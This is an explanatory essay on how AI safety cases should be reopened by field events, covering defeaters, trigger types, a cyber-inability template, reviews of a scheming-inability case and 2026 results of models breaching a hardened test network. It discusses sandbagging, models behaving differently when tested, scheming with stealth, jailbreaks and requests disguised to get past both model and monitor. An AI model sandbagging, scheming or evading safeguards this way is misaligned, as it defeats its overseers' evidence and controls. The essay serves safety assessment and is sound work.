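# Which field events should reopen an AI safety argument

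## Safety arguments and the events that can defeat them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted it after their own disasters. In these industries, the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them. AI developers have since borrowed the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

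Developers usually have to make the safety argument before the system goes into use. The accidents, near misses and discoveries that come afterwards are called field events. A near miss causes little or no harm but could have caused a great deal, and a discovery might be a worn part or a test that somebody carried out wrongly. Most field events have no bearing on whether the argument still holds, but a few do. An organisation that waits for an event before working out which kind it is facing will do so under pressure, often with money at stake. It can instead write down beforehand the conditions that oblige someone to look at the argument again, which are called reassessment triggers.

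### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument is valid. An invented example shows how they fit together. Take a passenger lift in a six-storey office building. The top claim of its safety case is that the lift is acceptably safe for carrying office workers between floors. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the conclusion depends on, and here two sub-claims sit under the top one:

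- The brake claim: the brake holds a fully loaded car at any floor.
- The door claim: the doors never press on a person hard enough to injure.

The evidence for the brake claim is a test report showing that the car did not move when engineers loaded it with 600 kg. The evidence for the door claim is a set of force measurements. The case also contains an assumption, a statement the argument accepts without support, that no more than eight people ride at once. The scope is this building and its current use, so the owner would need a new argument if a hospital moved in and began wheeling beds into the lift.

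The writer of a safety argument can attach a trigger for reopening it directly to one of its assumptions. Buhl and colleagues do this in their sketch of a safety case for an AI model. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and better surrounding software, plus some further training, and requires a new safety case once the model has used up that allowance.

It is uncertain how much safety cases contribute to safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them on face validity and that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. One reason to write a safety case is that it forces people to state what they are relying on, which makes it possible to say later that an event has contradicted it.

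### Defeaters

The lift argument supports its conclusion but does not prove it, since a brake can pass its test and fail the following week. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because new information can remove the premises' support for the conclusion even though every premise remains true. The term came from the philosophy of law. In the late 1940s H. L. A. Hart pointed out that special conditions can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract is satisfied. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to perception, and John Pollock developed it into a theory of reasons and their defeaters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. A defeater is a fact or possibility that, if true, gives reason to withdraw confidence in a claim or in the step that supports it.

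Pollock, in an essay also called *Defeasible Reasoning*, separates two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white, a black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater. A rebutting defeater need not be conclusive. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his report is also one, though ornithologists can be wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. If Simon, who is reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent, his warning undercuts Herbert's report. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

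Either kind of event can defeat the safety argument for the lift. If the car slides half a metre below its floor with eight people in it and the brake on, the brake claim is false and the event has rebutted it. If the maintenance firm instead finds that the scale it used for the brake test reads high, so that the 600 kg load was really 450 kg, the brake may well hold 600 kg, but nobody has shown that it does. An organisation that watches only for accidents will miss the faulty scale, because nothing has happened to the lift.

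In engineering, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* (2013) adds a third kind of defeater to Pollock's two. This is the undermining defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence itself. The paper's example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is rebutted. If Tweety is really a bat, the argument is undermined because its premise is false. If Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies, the argument is undercut because the premise is true but the conclusion is still in doubt. The extra category helps someone building an argument, but when deciding whether to reopen one, it makes little difference whether the evidence was wrong or only insufficient. Either way, the claim has lost its support and may still be true. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps to Pollock's two kinds, and "undercutting"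 can cover both cases.

The larger contribution of Goodenough and colleagues is a method they later named eliminative argumentation. They argue that confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. They write the result as *i*|*n*, read "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of doubts identified and *i* is the number eliminated. This is a count, not a probability. One of their worked examples examines the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. They list six doubts at the most detailed level and eliminate four, so confidence stands at 4|6. Both remaining doubts concern the logs that showed no user errors. The people in the trial may not have been typical users, and the conditions may not have been typical.

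A list like that is nearly a list of triggers. One doubt in the keypad example is that user errors caused by ambiguous markings will turn up in testing or early operation, which describes a field event before it happens. If a hospital reported that night staff were using the device in dim light, anyone with the list could see at once which open doubt the report related to.

### What a defeater does to the argument

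Assurance 2.0, a stricter method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives the most exact account of what happens when someone raises a defeater. Their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) treats each claim as true, false or unsupported. Attaching a defeater to a claim makes that claim unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the defeater yet, and the claims that depend on it also become unsupported, up to the top claim.

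"Unsupported" is deliberately weaker than "false". Suppose we argue that the lift is safe if the brake holds and the doors are gentle, and we then learn that the brake does not hold. The lift may still be safe, because there may be a separate catch that stops a falling car. Inferring that it is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. So reopening a safety case is not an admission that the system is dangerous, though fear of seeming to admit this is an obvious reason for an organisation to leave the case closed.

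*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes several possible outcomes of investigating a defeater. If the defeater is a false alarm, the argument stands and the doubt stays on record for later reviewers. If the defeater is valid, the developers must either change the argument, and possibly the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk, provided they judge it insignificant enough.

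Assurance 2.0 is in some tension with the idea of field triggers. It requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe active defeaters as a temporary feature of development and review. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a safety case is always open to revision when new information appears. The two positions are compatible if people judge indefeasibility on the information they have at the time, but someone then has to arrange for later information to reach them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI model, recommends a route for investigating post-deployment defeaters as rapidly as possible, starting with the most significant.

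Their arithmetic shows why one defeater can matter so much. They took a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and treated the components as independent. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is roughly 0.95. If a field event then lowers confidence in one component to 90%, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%, even if the other six are unaffected. An argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim would lose less.

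*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attempt to put these ideas into a usable form. Each card describes one defeater. It records the claim affected, the defeater's source (such as an incident database), the event or condition that activates it, and how people will monitor it. One example challenges the claim that a small drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. In glare or partial cloud, the drone's sensors give conflicting readings and it wavers between avoiding an object and ignoring it, which happened in 15 of 100 test missions. Gohar and colleagues also observe that existing schemes for keeping safety cases current depend on triggers specified in advance and cope badly with changes in context. The cards themselves have barely been tested. Gohar and colleagues work through two case studies and leave tests with users for later. They also warn that a developer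 could fill the cards with easy doubts and leave out the serious ones.

### Severity, novelty and contradiction

Organisations define reassessment triggers in three main ways. A severity threshold is met when an event caused, or could have caused, a set level of harm. A novelty threshold is met when the event differs from what the safety documents already describe. A claim-based trigger applies when the event contradicts a claim or an assumption, or removes the evidence for one.

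The tests can disagree completely. Suppose the lift's safety case lists overloading and trips at the threshold as known hazards, and the owner has accepted one serious trip every ten years. The table applies one simple version of each test to three events.

| Event | Severity: did someone need hospital treatment? | Novelty: is it missing from the hazard list? | Claim: does it contradict the argument? |
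|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger trips at the threshold and breaks a wrist, the first such injury in ten years | Yes | No | No |
| After a power cut the display in the car shows the wrong floor | No | Yes | No |
| Ten people ride up together after a party, without incident | No | No | Yes: the argument assumes at most eight |

Everyone in the building will hear about the broken wrist, but it doesn't affect the safety argument. The party, which nobody will mention, does affect it because it violates one of the argument's assumptions.

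A receptionist can apply a severity threshold without having read the safety case, but the threshold responds late, at least if it counts only actual harm. Counting potential harm helps, and might catch the case of the ten passengers, but then someone must judge what could have happened, and people will disagree.

A novelty threshold depends on how the hazard list is worded. If the list contains an entry as broad as "malfunction of the car", almost no event will count as new. The threshold also doesn't account for how often events happen. Three broken wrists in a year would contradict the accepted rate of one in ten years, but none of them would count as new.

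The claim-based trigger goes most directly to the question, and I would not expect anyone to apply it well without two things in place.

An event can contradict a safety argument's claims only if they are specific enough, which depends on their logical form. Somebody must also be collecting the information that would reveal a contradiction, as makers of self-driving cars do with safety performance indicators. Even then, a trigger based on contradictions covers only what people wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby single out missing assumptions, which people make without being aware of them, as a special source of error. An event that violates a missing assumption contradicts nothing in the written argument, so a novelty threshold may be the only way to catch it.

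### Reporting, repairing and re-examining

People may respond to an event in three separate ways, and doing one can look like doing all three. They may report the event to a regulator, an insurer or another operator. They may find the cause and repair it. They may also re-examine the safety argument by checking which claims the event affects and whether those claims still have support.

Suppose the lift's brake slips, the building manager files a report that afternoon, and a mechanic fits new brake linings the next day. Both have done their jobs, but the safety case still rests on a test of the old linings. The repair has also created a defeater that Goodenough and colleagues include in the keypad example, namely that the current design is not the one the reviewers examined. Nobody has asked why a brake that passed its test slipped. If the test was poor, every other lift that passed it is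 in question too.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, treat re-examination as a separate task. New evidence, new regulations and design changes can all challenge a safety case during a system's life, and engineers must assess how each challenge affects the original argument. Kelly and McDermid report that many engineers find this difficult. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, attributes some of the difficulty to the fact that a case can contain thousands of interconnected nodes, and a small change to the system may affect many parts of the argument. The effort required is a fair reason not to reopen the case after every event, but it is also why the work gets skipped. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to the risk that safety cases become a paper exercise,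 and Feakins and colleagues recall an older complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware".

The faulty scale is a reason to re-examine the safety argument, even though there is no accident to report and perhaps nothing to repair. The broken wrist may require a report and a strip of yellow tape without giving any reason to revisit the argument.

### Five questions

Nuclear operators, drug companies, airlines and AI developers have all had to decide which events reopen a safety judgement, and their answers differ. We can compare their arrangements using five questions.

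1. Which claim is at stake? For the slipping brake it is the brake claim. Where no written argument exists, the claim has to be reconstructed from what the operator was evidently relying on.
2. What counts as a trigger? The wording may refer to severity, novelty, a contradicted claim, or some mixture.
3. Who decides that an event has met the trigger? The lift's owner knows the most about the lift and also loses the most if it stops.
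4. How fast must they act? There are two clocks, one running from the event to the decision that the trigger applies, and another from that decision to the end of the re-examination. A rule may set a limit for one and leave the other open.
5. What happens to operation in the meantime? The owner can close the lift, limit it to four passengers, or let it run as before. If it runs as before, people are riding on a claim that has, for the moment, lost its support.

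## An argument that an AI model cannot help with serious cyberattacks

An AI developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, even if someone removes every safeguard. This is called an inability argument. Developers largely relied on such arguments in 2024, often without writing them down. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. The template concerns a hypothetical system, and its claim of inability no longer holds for the strongest AI models. It is still a good place to start because its steps are explicit enough for a reader to name the event that would invalidate each one.

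### From acceptable risk to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it into two claims, one about known kinds of attack and one about kinds nobody has seen yet.

For known kinds of attack, the developer claims that the system gives attackers no "uplift" in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state, and a system gives uplift if it lets someone work at the level of a higher tier. In their example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who knows little or nothing about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer claims that the system cannot bring this person up to the level of an apprentice with one to three years' professional experience.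 The targets are weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as water and energy supply. Goemans and colleagues chose an easy form of attack, reasoning that a system that cannot help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.

Evaluators can't test the model on a real power grid, so they use "capture the flag" puzzles as proxy tasks. The solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set of puzzles tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. The pass marks are based on how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, as measured in trials or estimated by experts. If the model's scores stay below the apprentice mark, the developer concludes that it gives a non-expert no uplift.

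That conclusion also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. The score would understate what the system can do if they used clumsy prompts or poor tools, or if the system underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Which event would defeat each claim

The table takes the claims about known kinds of attack in order and pairs each with an invented event.

| What the developer claims | Event | Effect on the claim of no uplift |
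|---|---|---|
| The system cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level against critical infrastructure | Police trace a break-in at a water company to a data analyst who relied on the system | Rebuts it |
| The case examines the easiest ways to cause harm | Novices use the system to run a skilled phishing campaign, which nobody had tested | Rebuts it by another route |
| The puzzles predict real ability | The system, which failed the puzzles, finds a serious flaw in widely used software | Undercuts it |
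| The pass marks match real attackers | A new trial shows that working apprentices score far lower than the developer assumed | Undercuts it |
| The evaluators tested every relevant way of using the system | Users link several copies of the system into a team | Undercuts it |
| The recorded scores are correct | A reviewer finds that the grading program rejected right answers | Undercuts it |
| The evaluators drew out the system's full ability | An outside programmer publishes software that doubles its score | Undercuts it |
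| The system did not underperform on purpose | Researchers find that it scores lower when the prompt looks like a test | Undercuts it |

Only the first two events are attacks. The developer will learn of the other six, if at all, from a research paper or an internal review. Goemans and colleagues do recommend following public leaderboards and developer forums for new ways of getting better performance from similar models, but they add that some people have reasons to keep such improvements to themselves.

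Harm could also increase without contradicting any of these claims. If apprentices used the system to launch fifty times as many apprentice-quality attacks, the damage could be enormous even though nobody had moved up a tier. The claim of no uplift would still be true, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks among the questions their template leaves open.

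The claim about new kinds of attack has different support, because evaluators cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues rely on evidence of monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case if monitoring finds a new risk, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The objection is fair, because the claim is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, and a plan for responding to an attack does not show that none will happen. A single novel attack would refute the claim, even if staff noticed it within the hour and followed every protocol.

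*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* fills the gap with a more modest argument that uses invented figures. The developer detects a new type of attack within one day and takes the system offline within seven, and an attack will not do more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The damage limit is based on the example's premise that no novel attack has ever cost that much in the seven days after its detection. If a real withdrawal takes nine days, the seven-day claim is false. If a novel attack costs $2 billion in the week after its detection, the historical claim is false, and the developer has a reason to reopen its safety case even if the attackers used no AI.

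The template only partly specifies who must act and how fast. The developer runs the protocols and should take the system offline "promptly" if there is evidence that the safety case is failing, but the template sets no deadline. Goemans and colleagues list developers' strong incentives against shutting a model down as a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that staff who carried out the emergency protocol in a drill may not follow it under pressure. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, no protocol can take it offline, and Goemans and colleagues say the original safety case then needs more foresight.

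### The form of a claim fixes what can defeat it

Only observations that a claim rules out can rebut it. These depend on the claim's logical form, so a developer can work out in advance, from the wording, which events would rebut it.

One verified counterexample disproves the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. The first report of a missed attack may be mistaken, so until someone has checked it, the claim about monitoring is unsupported but not disproved.

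An inability claim means that no attempt within the stated scope succeeds, so one success refutes it, even after a thousand failures. The developer has to specify who is trying, with what tools and budget, and against what target. If any of this is vague, the developer can answer each demonstration by saying the claim never covered that case, which makes the claim impossible to refute and leaves the reader with very little information.

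A claim of the form "if A, then B" is contradicted only by a case of A without B. For example, a developer may claim that nobody can extract a working attack program while the monitoring is on. An extraction during a monitoring outage doesn't contradict that claim, though the outage may contradict a separate assumption that the monitoring never goes down. Likewise, a month without incidents is not evidence for the claim if the monitoring was off.

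A claim that compares a system with something else can become false even if the system doesn't change. Uplift, for example, compares what a person can do with the system to what they can do with an internet search. A developer may also argue that restricting access to its model protects the public because models that anyone can download are much weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that downloadable models trailed the leading models in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this did not show whether downloadable models would match the leading models' latest jumps in ability. A developer that relies on this lag needs a trigger tied to other companies' releases, because its own incident reports won't show that the lag has shrunk.

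Rate claims are harder to contradict, because they allow for some failures. If a developer claims that its model gives harmful help in one conversation per million, the expected number of failures in two million conversations is two. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. The chance of three or more failures is then about 32%, so three failures are no reason to doubt the claimed rate. The chance of seven or more is about 0.5%, so after seven failures it is more reasonable to doubt the rate than to blame bad luck.

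A trigger set at seven failures would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would often miss a real increase in the failure rate. If the true rate were three per million, the developer would expect six failures, and the chance of reaching seven would be only about 39%. Over 20 million conversations, a trigger at 33 failures has the same 0.5% chance of a false alarm and would almost certainly catch the tripled rate, but the model would have failed about 60 times by the end. Even if the claimed rate is correct, a developer that applies the seven-failure trigger to a hundred successive batches of two million conversations has a better than one in three chance of at least one false alarm.

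The calculation assumes the failures are independent. If someone posts a trick for getting round the model's refusals and seven people copy it, the seven failures have a single cause and the 0.5% no longer applies. The cluster is still a reason to re-examine the argument, because it contradicts the assumption of independence. A failure rate also doesn't measure how serious each failure is, so a developer that relies on a failure rate needs a separate trigger for a single very serious failure.

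A probability stated in a claim is different from confidence in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose forecasts of sun come true 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. A developer can move uncertainty from its confidence in a claim into the claim itself by replacing "the system poses no cyber risk" with "the probability of more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%". The weaker claim is easier to support, but fewer events can contradict it and so warn the developer of a problem.

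### Losing the evidence without an incident

Researchers might discover that a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Its low scores would then no longer show that it is weak, because a strong model hiding its ability would also score low.

As partial protection against this, Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators train the model further on worked examples of the task. They reason that a model could not keep hiding its ability through such training unless that ability had jumped suddenly. They also note that the examples may suit the model badly, that the training may not carry over to new problems, and that a state may have better private examples than the evaluators do. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag, and they treated sandbagging as a minor problem for an argument about misuse.

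Reviewers in 2026 were more concerned about it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines an inability argument that Google DeepMind published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so DeepMind concludes that it cannot cause such harm.

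DeepMind had supported the first premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can never cause severe harm. The reviewers attacked the premise with counterexamples in which people caused such harm without needing stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

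CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which starts at $1 billion of losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold. The losses from CrowdStrike's update were well above it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. The claim that the reviewers quote is not limited to deliberate sabotage, though DeepMind could reply that sabotage is what it had in mind and that CrowdStrike's update was an accident. Unless the harm is defined in advance, people who disagree about whether an event contradicts the claim have no way to settle the question.

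The reviewers then asked whether the test results were more likely if the claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's own tests of stealth and awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks these abilities in actual use. They noted that DeepMind had given no proof that the model was not sandbagging.

The reviewers' criticism most directly relevant to triggers is that DeepMind never states in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind is also working to increase some of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on, since a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. An argument of this kind will stop holding once the developer succeeds, and someone has to notice when that happens. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish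 whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment, but they judged it by the standard such a decision would require. They also called it unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, which partly explains why they could find so much wrong with it.

Feakins and colleagues trace such weaknesses to the stage at which AI developers write their safety cases. In their account, the developer finishes the model, tests it, finds nothing seriously wrong and presents this as the reason it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers test their products too, but their argument also rests on design decisions they made years earlier to reduce the chance of harm. If something undercuts the tests, the aircraft maker still has those other reasons, but the AI developer may have none. Goemans and colleagues say that their template covers only the decision to deploy, and they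 provide for monitoring afterwards. Even so, a developer that relied on the template alone would have little left to support its main claim if the test scores lost their value.

### How the inability claim fared in 2026

The claim of inability has since failed in stages for OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the "High" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, met the higher "Critical" threshold. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The announcement left the claim that Astra lacked these abilities unsupported, although it did not establish that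 Astra had them.

After an outside test in September, the security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses across a range of targets. The model averaged 100% on the firm's individual tests of vulnerability research, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so a developer could still have made the narrower claim that the model was unable to break into well-defended systems.

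On 1 December AISI published results that bear on that narrower claim. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

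There were enough runs to rule out luck. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer.

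AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. This is the right condition for testing an inability argument, because the developer claims that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards. Nobody can therefore defend the template's claim by pointing out that they were off. For most other purposes this is a serious limitation, since ordinary users have the safeguards on.

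Other limits of the test do matter, and Zorz (2026) lists them in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, drawing on AISI's technical report. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or other active response to intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models only had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A misconfigured router also let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better start than AISI had intended.

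AISI did not measure how much these two models help a human attacker, so the test does not directly show uplift for a data analyst. But the models received only the objective and a starting machine, and worked out the rest themselves by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. A person who could set up such a run would need to write little more than a sentence, and the median cost is well below the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow a non-expert. For networks like Zero Energy, the template's claim that the models are unable to help is false. For a power company with a security team actively monitoring its network, the claim has not been refuted, but there are no good grounds for making it. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

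Irregular's finding and AISI's may both be correct, because "fully hardened" may mean stronger defenses than Zero Energy had. A developer that wants to keep the narrower claim now has to define "hardened", and the claim will cover fewer systems than it did in September.

The result also affects arguments unrelated to OpenAI. A hospital may have judged its network safe on the assumption that only skilled and expensive attackers could get through. That judgement can become wrong without any change at the hospital, because it depends on what attackers can do as well as on the hospital's defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

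### What safeguards have to show instead

Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives to an inability argument. A control argument is that the system cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. OpenAI has described a set of safeguards for the Astra models, so the argument for them must now be mainly a control argument. Its claims differ from "the model cannot", and different events defeat them.

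The model's refusals are the first safeguard. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A single successful jailbreak does not contradict Astra's rate, because 8.5% of the test requests already get through. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same tests, someone who tried 20 times would have a better than 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitoring may catch the person before the twentieth. Refusals are not enough by themselves, so the safety argument also depends on further safeguards.

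OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. If OpenAI claims that all of these now fail, one old jailbreak that works again refutes the claim. A new jailbreak shows how narrow the claim is without refuting it.

Other claims depend on who is using the model. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals a version called GPT-5.6-Cyber. It answered 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in testing, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The safety claim for the less restricted version has to be that the risk is acceptable if only vetted defenders have access. An answer that explains a break-in technique to a vetted defender does not contradict this claim. The theft of a password for one vetted account is a serious event, even before the thief uses the model, because the condition no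 longer holds.

The remaining claim is that the safeguards work in combination, which developers can easily assume without writing it down. Suppose a model's refusals fail once in 100 attacks and a separate monitor also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 attacks. But suppose 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both at once, such as a way of disguising requests that gets past both the model and the monitor. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. It occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Independent failures of the two safeguards also coincide with probability (0.9 × 0.01)^2 = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900 attacks.

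Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Even if only 1% of failures were shared, the total risk would be about 1 in 5,000, twice the risk with independent safeguards. Shared failures are plausible for AI safeguards because a developer may build the monitor from a model much like the one it monitors and train both on similar examples.

The developer has to record how every safeguard performed in every attack, including the attacks that another safeguard stopped, because separate failure counts will not reveal whether safeguards fail together. Suppose the refusals and the monitor each fail ten times in 1,000 attacks, exactly as claimed. If both failed in two of those attacks, the claim that they are independent is doubtful. Two or more double failures have a probability of about 0.5% if the safeguards are independent, and about 29% if a tenth of their failures are shared.

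## Self-driving cars: measurements tied to claims

A developer that records every failure still has to decide which numbers would count against its safety argument. Makers of self-driving cars can use the method in UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of the standard, which requires the maker to write a safety case and attach safety performance indicators to it. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured value with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the value falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to repair the argument.

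### What turns a measurement into an indicator

Engineers measure many things that are not indicators. How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. A measurement that does concern safety still needs a threshold. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. Whether that is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors catch, and the safety case has to include a limit on misses for the whole system.

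Here is an invented indicator written out in full.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Measurement | Illegal passes, counted by reviewers using video from the cars and from cameras on the buses |
| Threshold | Seven or more |
| Time window | The latest four weeks, in which the fleet meets about 20,000 stopped school buses |
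| Response | Within a day, the operator keeps its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. Within a week, engineers find the cause and re-examine the claim. A safety officer who does not run the taxi service decides when the cars return |

Like the threshold of seven harmful conversations in the cyber example, this threshold allows for bad luck. At the claimed rate, the fleet would reach it in only about one window in 200. A sensible maker would add a second indicator that counts how often a car passes a bus while a child is crossing the road, with a threshold of one.

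Koopman and Kane's definition is too strong for a rate claim like this one, because a violation only leaves the claim unsupported until someone has investigated. They allow for this when they discuss a budget of one incident per 100 million km, where the maker has to check the whole fleet's record before judging a single incident.

An indicator that stays within its threshold proves less than a violation does, because the claim can still be false, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. UL 4600 therefore does not let makers rely only on lagging indicators, such as collisions, which record harm after it happens. They also need leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can reveal a problem earlier. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering the cars' speed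 to grounding the fleet. A larger fleet leaves less time to choose between them.

The maker sets its own thresholds. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having acceptable risk, as specified in the safety case, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that this leaves the meaning of "safe" to whoever writes the case. A maker that claimed 1 pass in 100 encounters would expect 200 passes every four weeks, so its indicator would not trigger during most of what a school district would call a crisis.

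### From cars to AI models

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" in 2015, with an aviation example. They wanted engineers to keep identifying an argument's weak points, monitoring them, analysing the results and responding for as long as the system was in use. Ratiu and colleagues object that this early work did not explain how to define the monitors or connect their readings to particular claims, a connection that indicators provide.

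*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas for AI models, using the cyber inability template as its example. It proposes keeping the argument in a form that software can check, so that when a test result or an indicator changes, the software can identify the claims that depend on it. The paper calls this revision semi-automated. People still have to decide what the change means and whether the model should stay in use.

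Later proposals automate more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool that updates the safety case after every round of design or testing, and another that a government body or other outside reviewer uses to check it. The paper also identifies an event that many organisations would miss, in which a supplier changes, without notice, the model on which a company has built its product. The company's test results then describe a system it no longer uses.

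Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* goes furthest, replacing human approval of a release with an automatic gate. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record with a value, a method and a link to the logs, and the gate compares the records with a written policy. In one example, software treats a question-answering system as "truthful" if its data carry a certain certificate and its document search scores above 0.90 on a test. People still have to choose the 0.90 threshold and decide that these two conditions amount to truthfulness. If users reported many false answers while both conditions held, the gate would keep approving releases until somebody changed the policy.

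### The Cruise crash of October 2023

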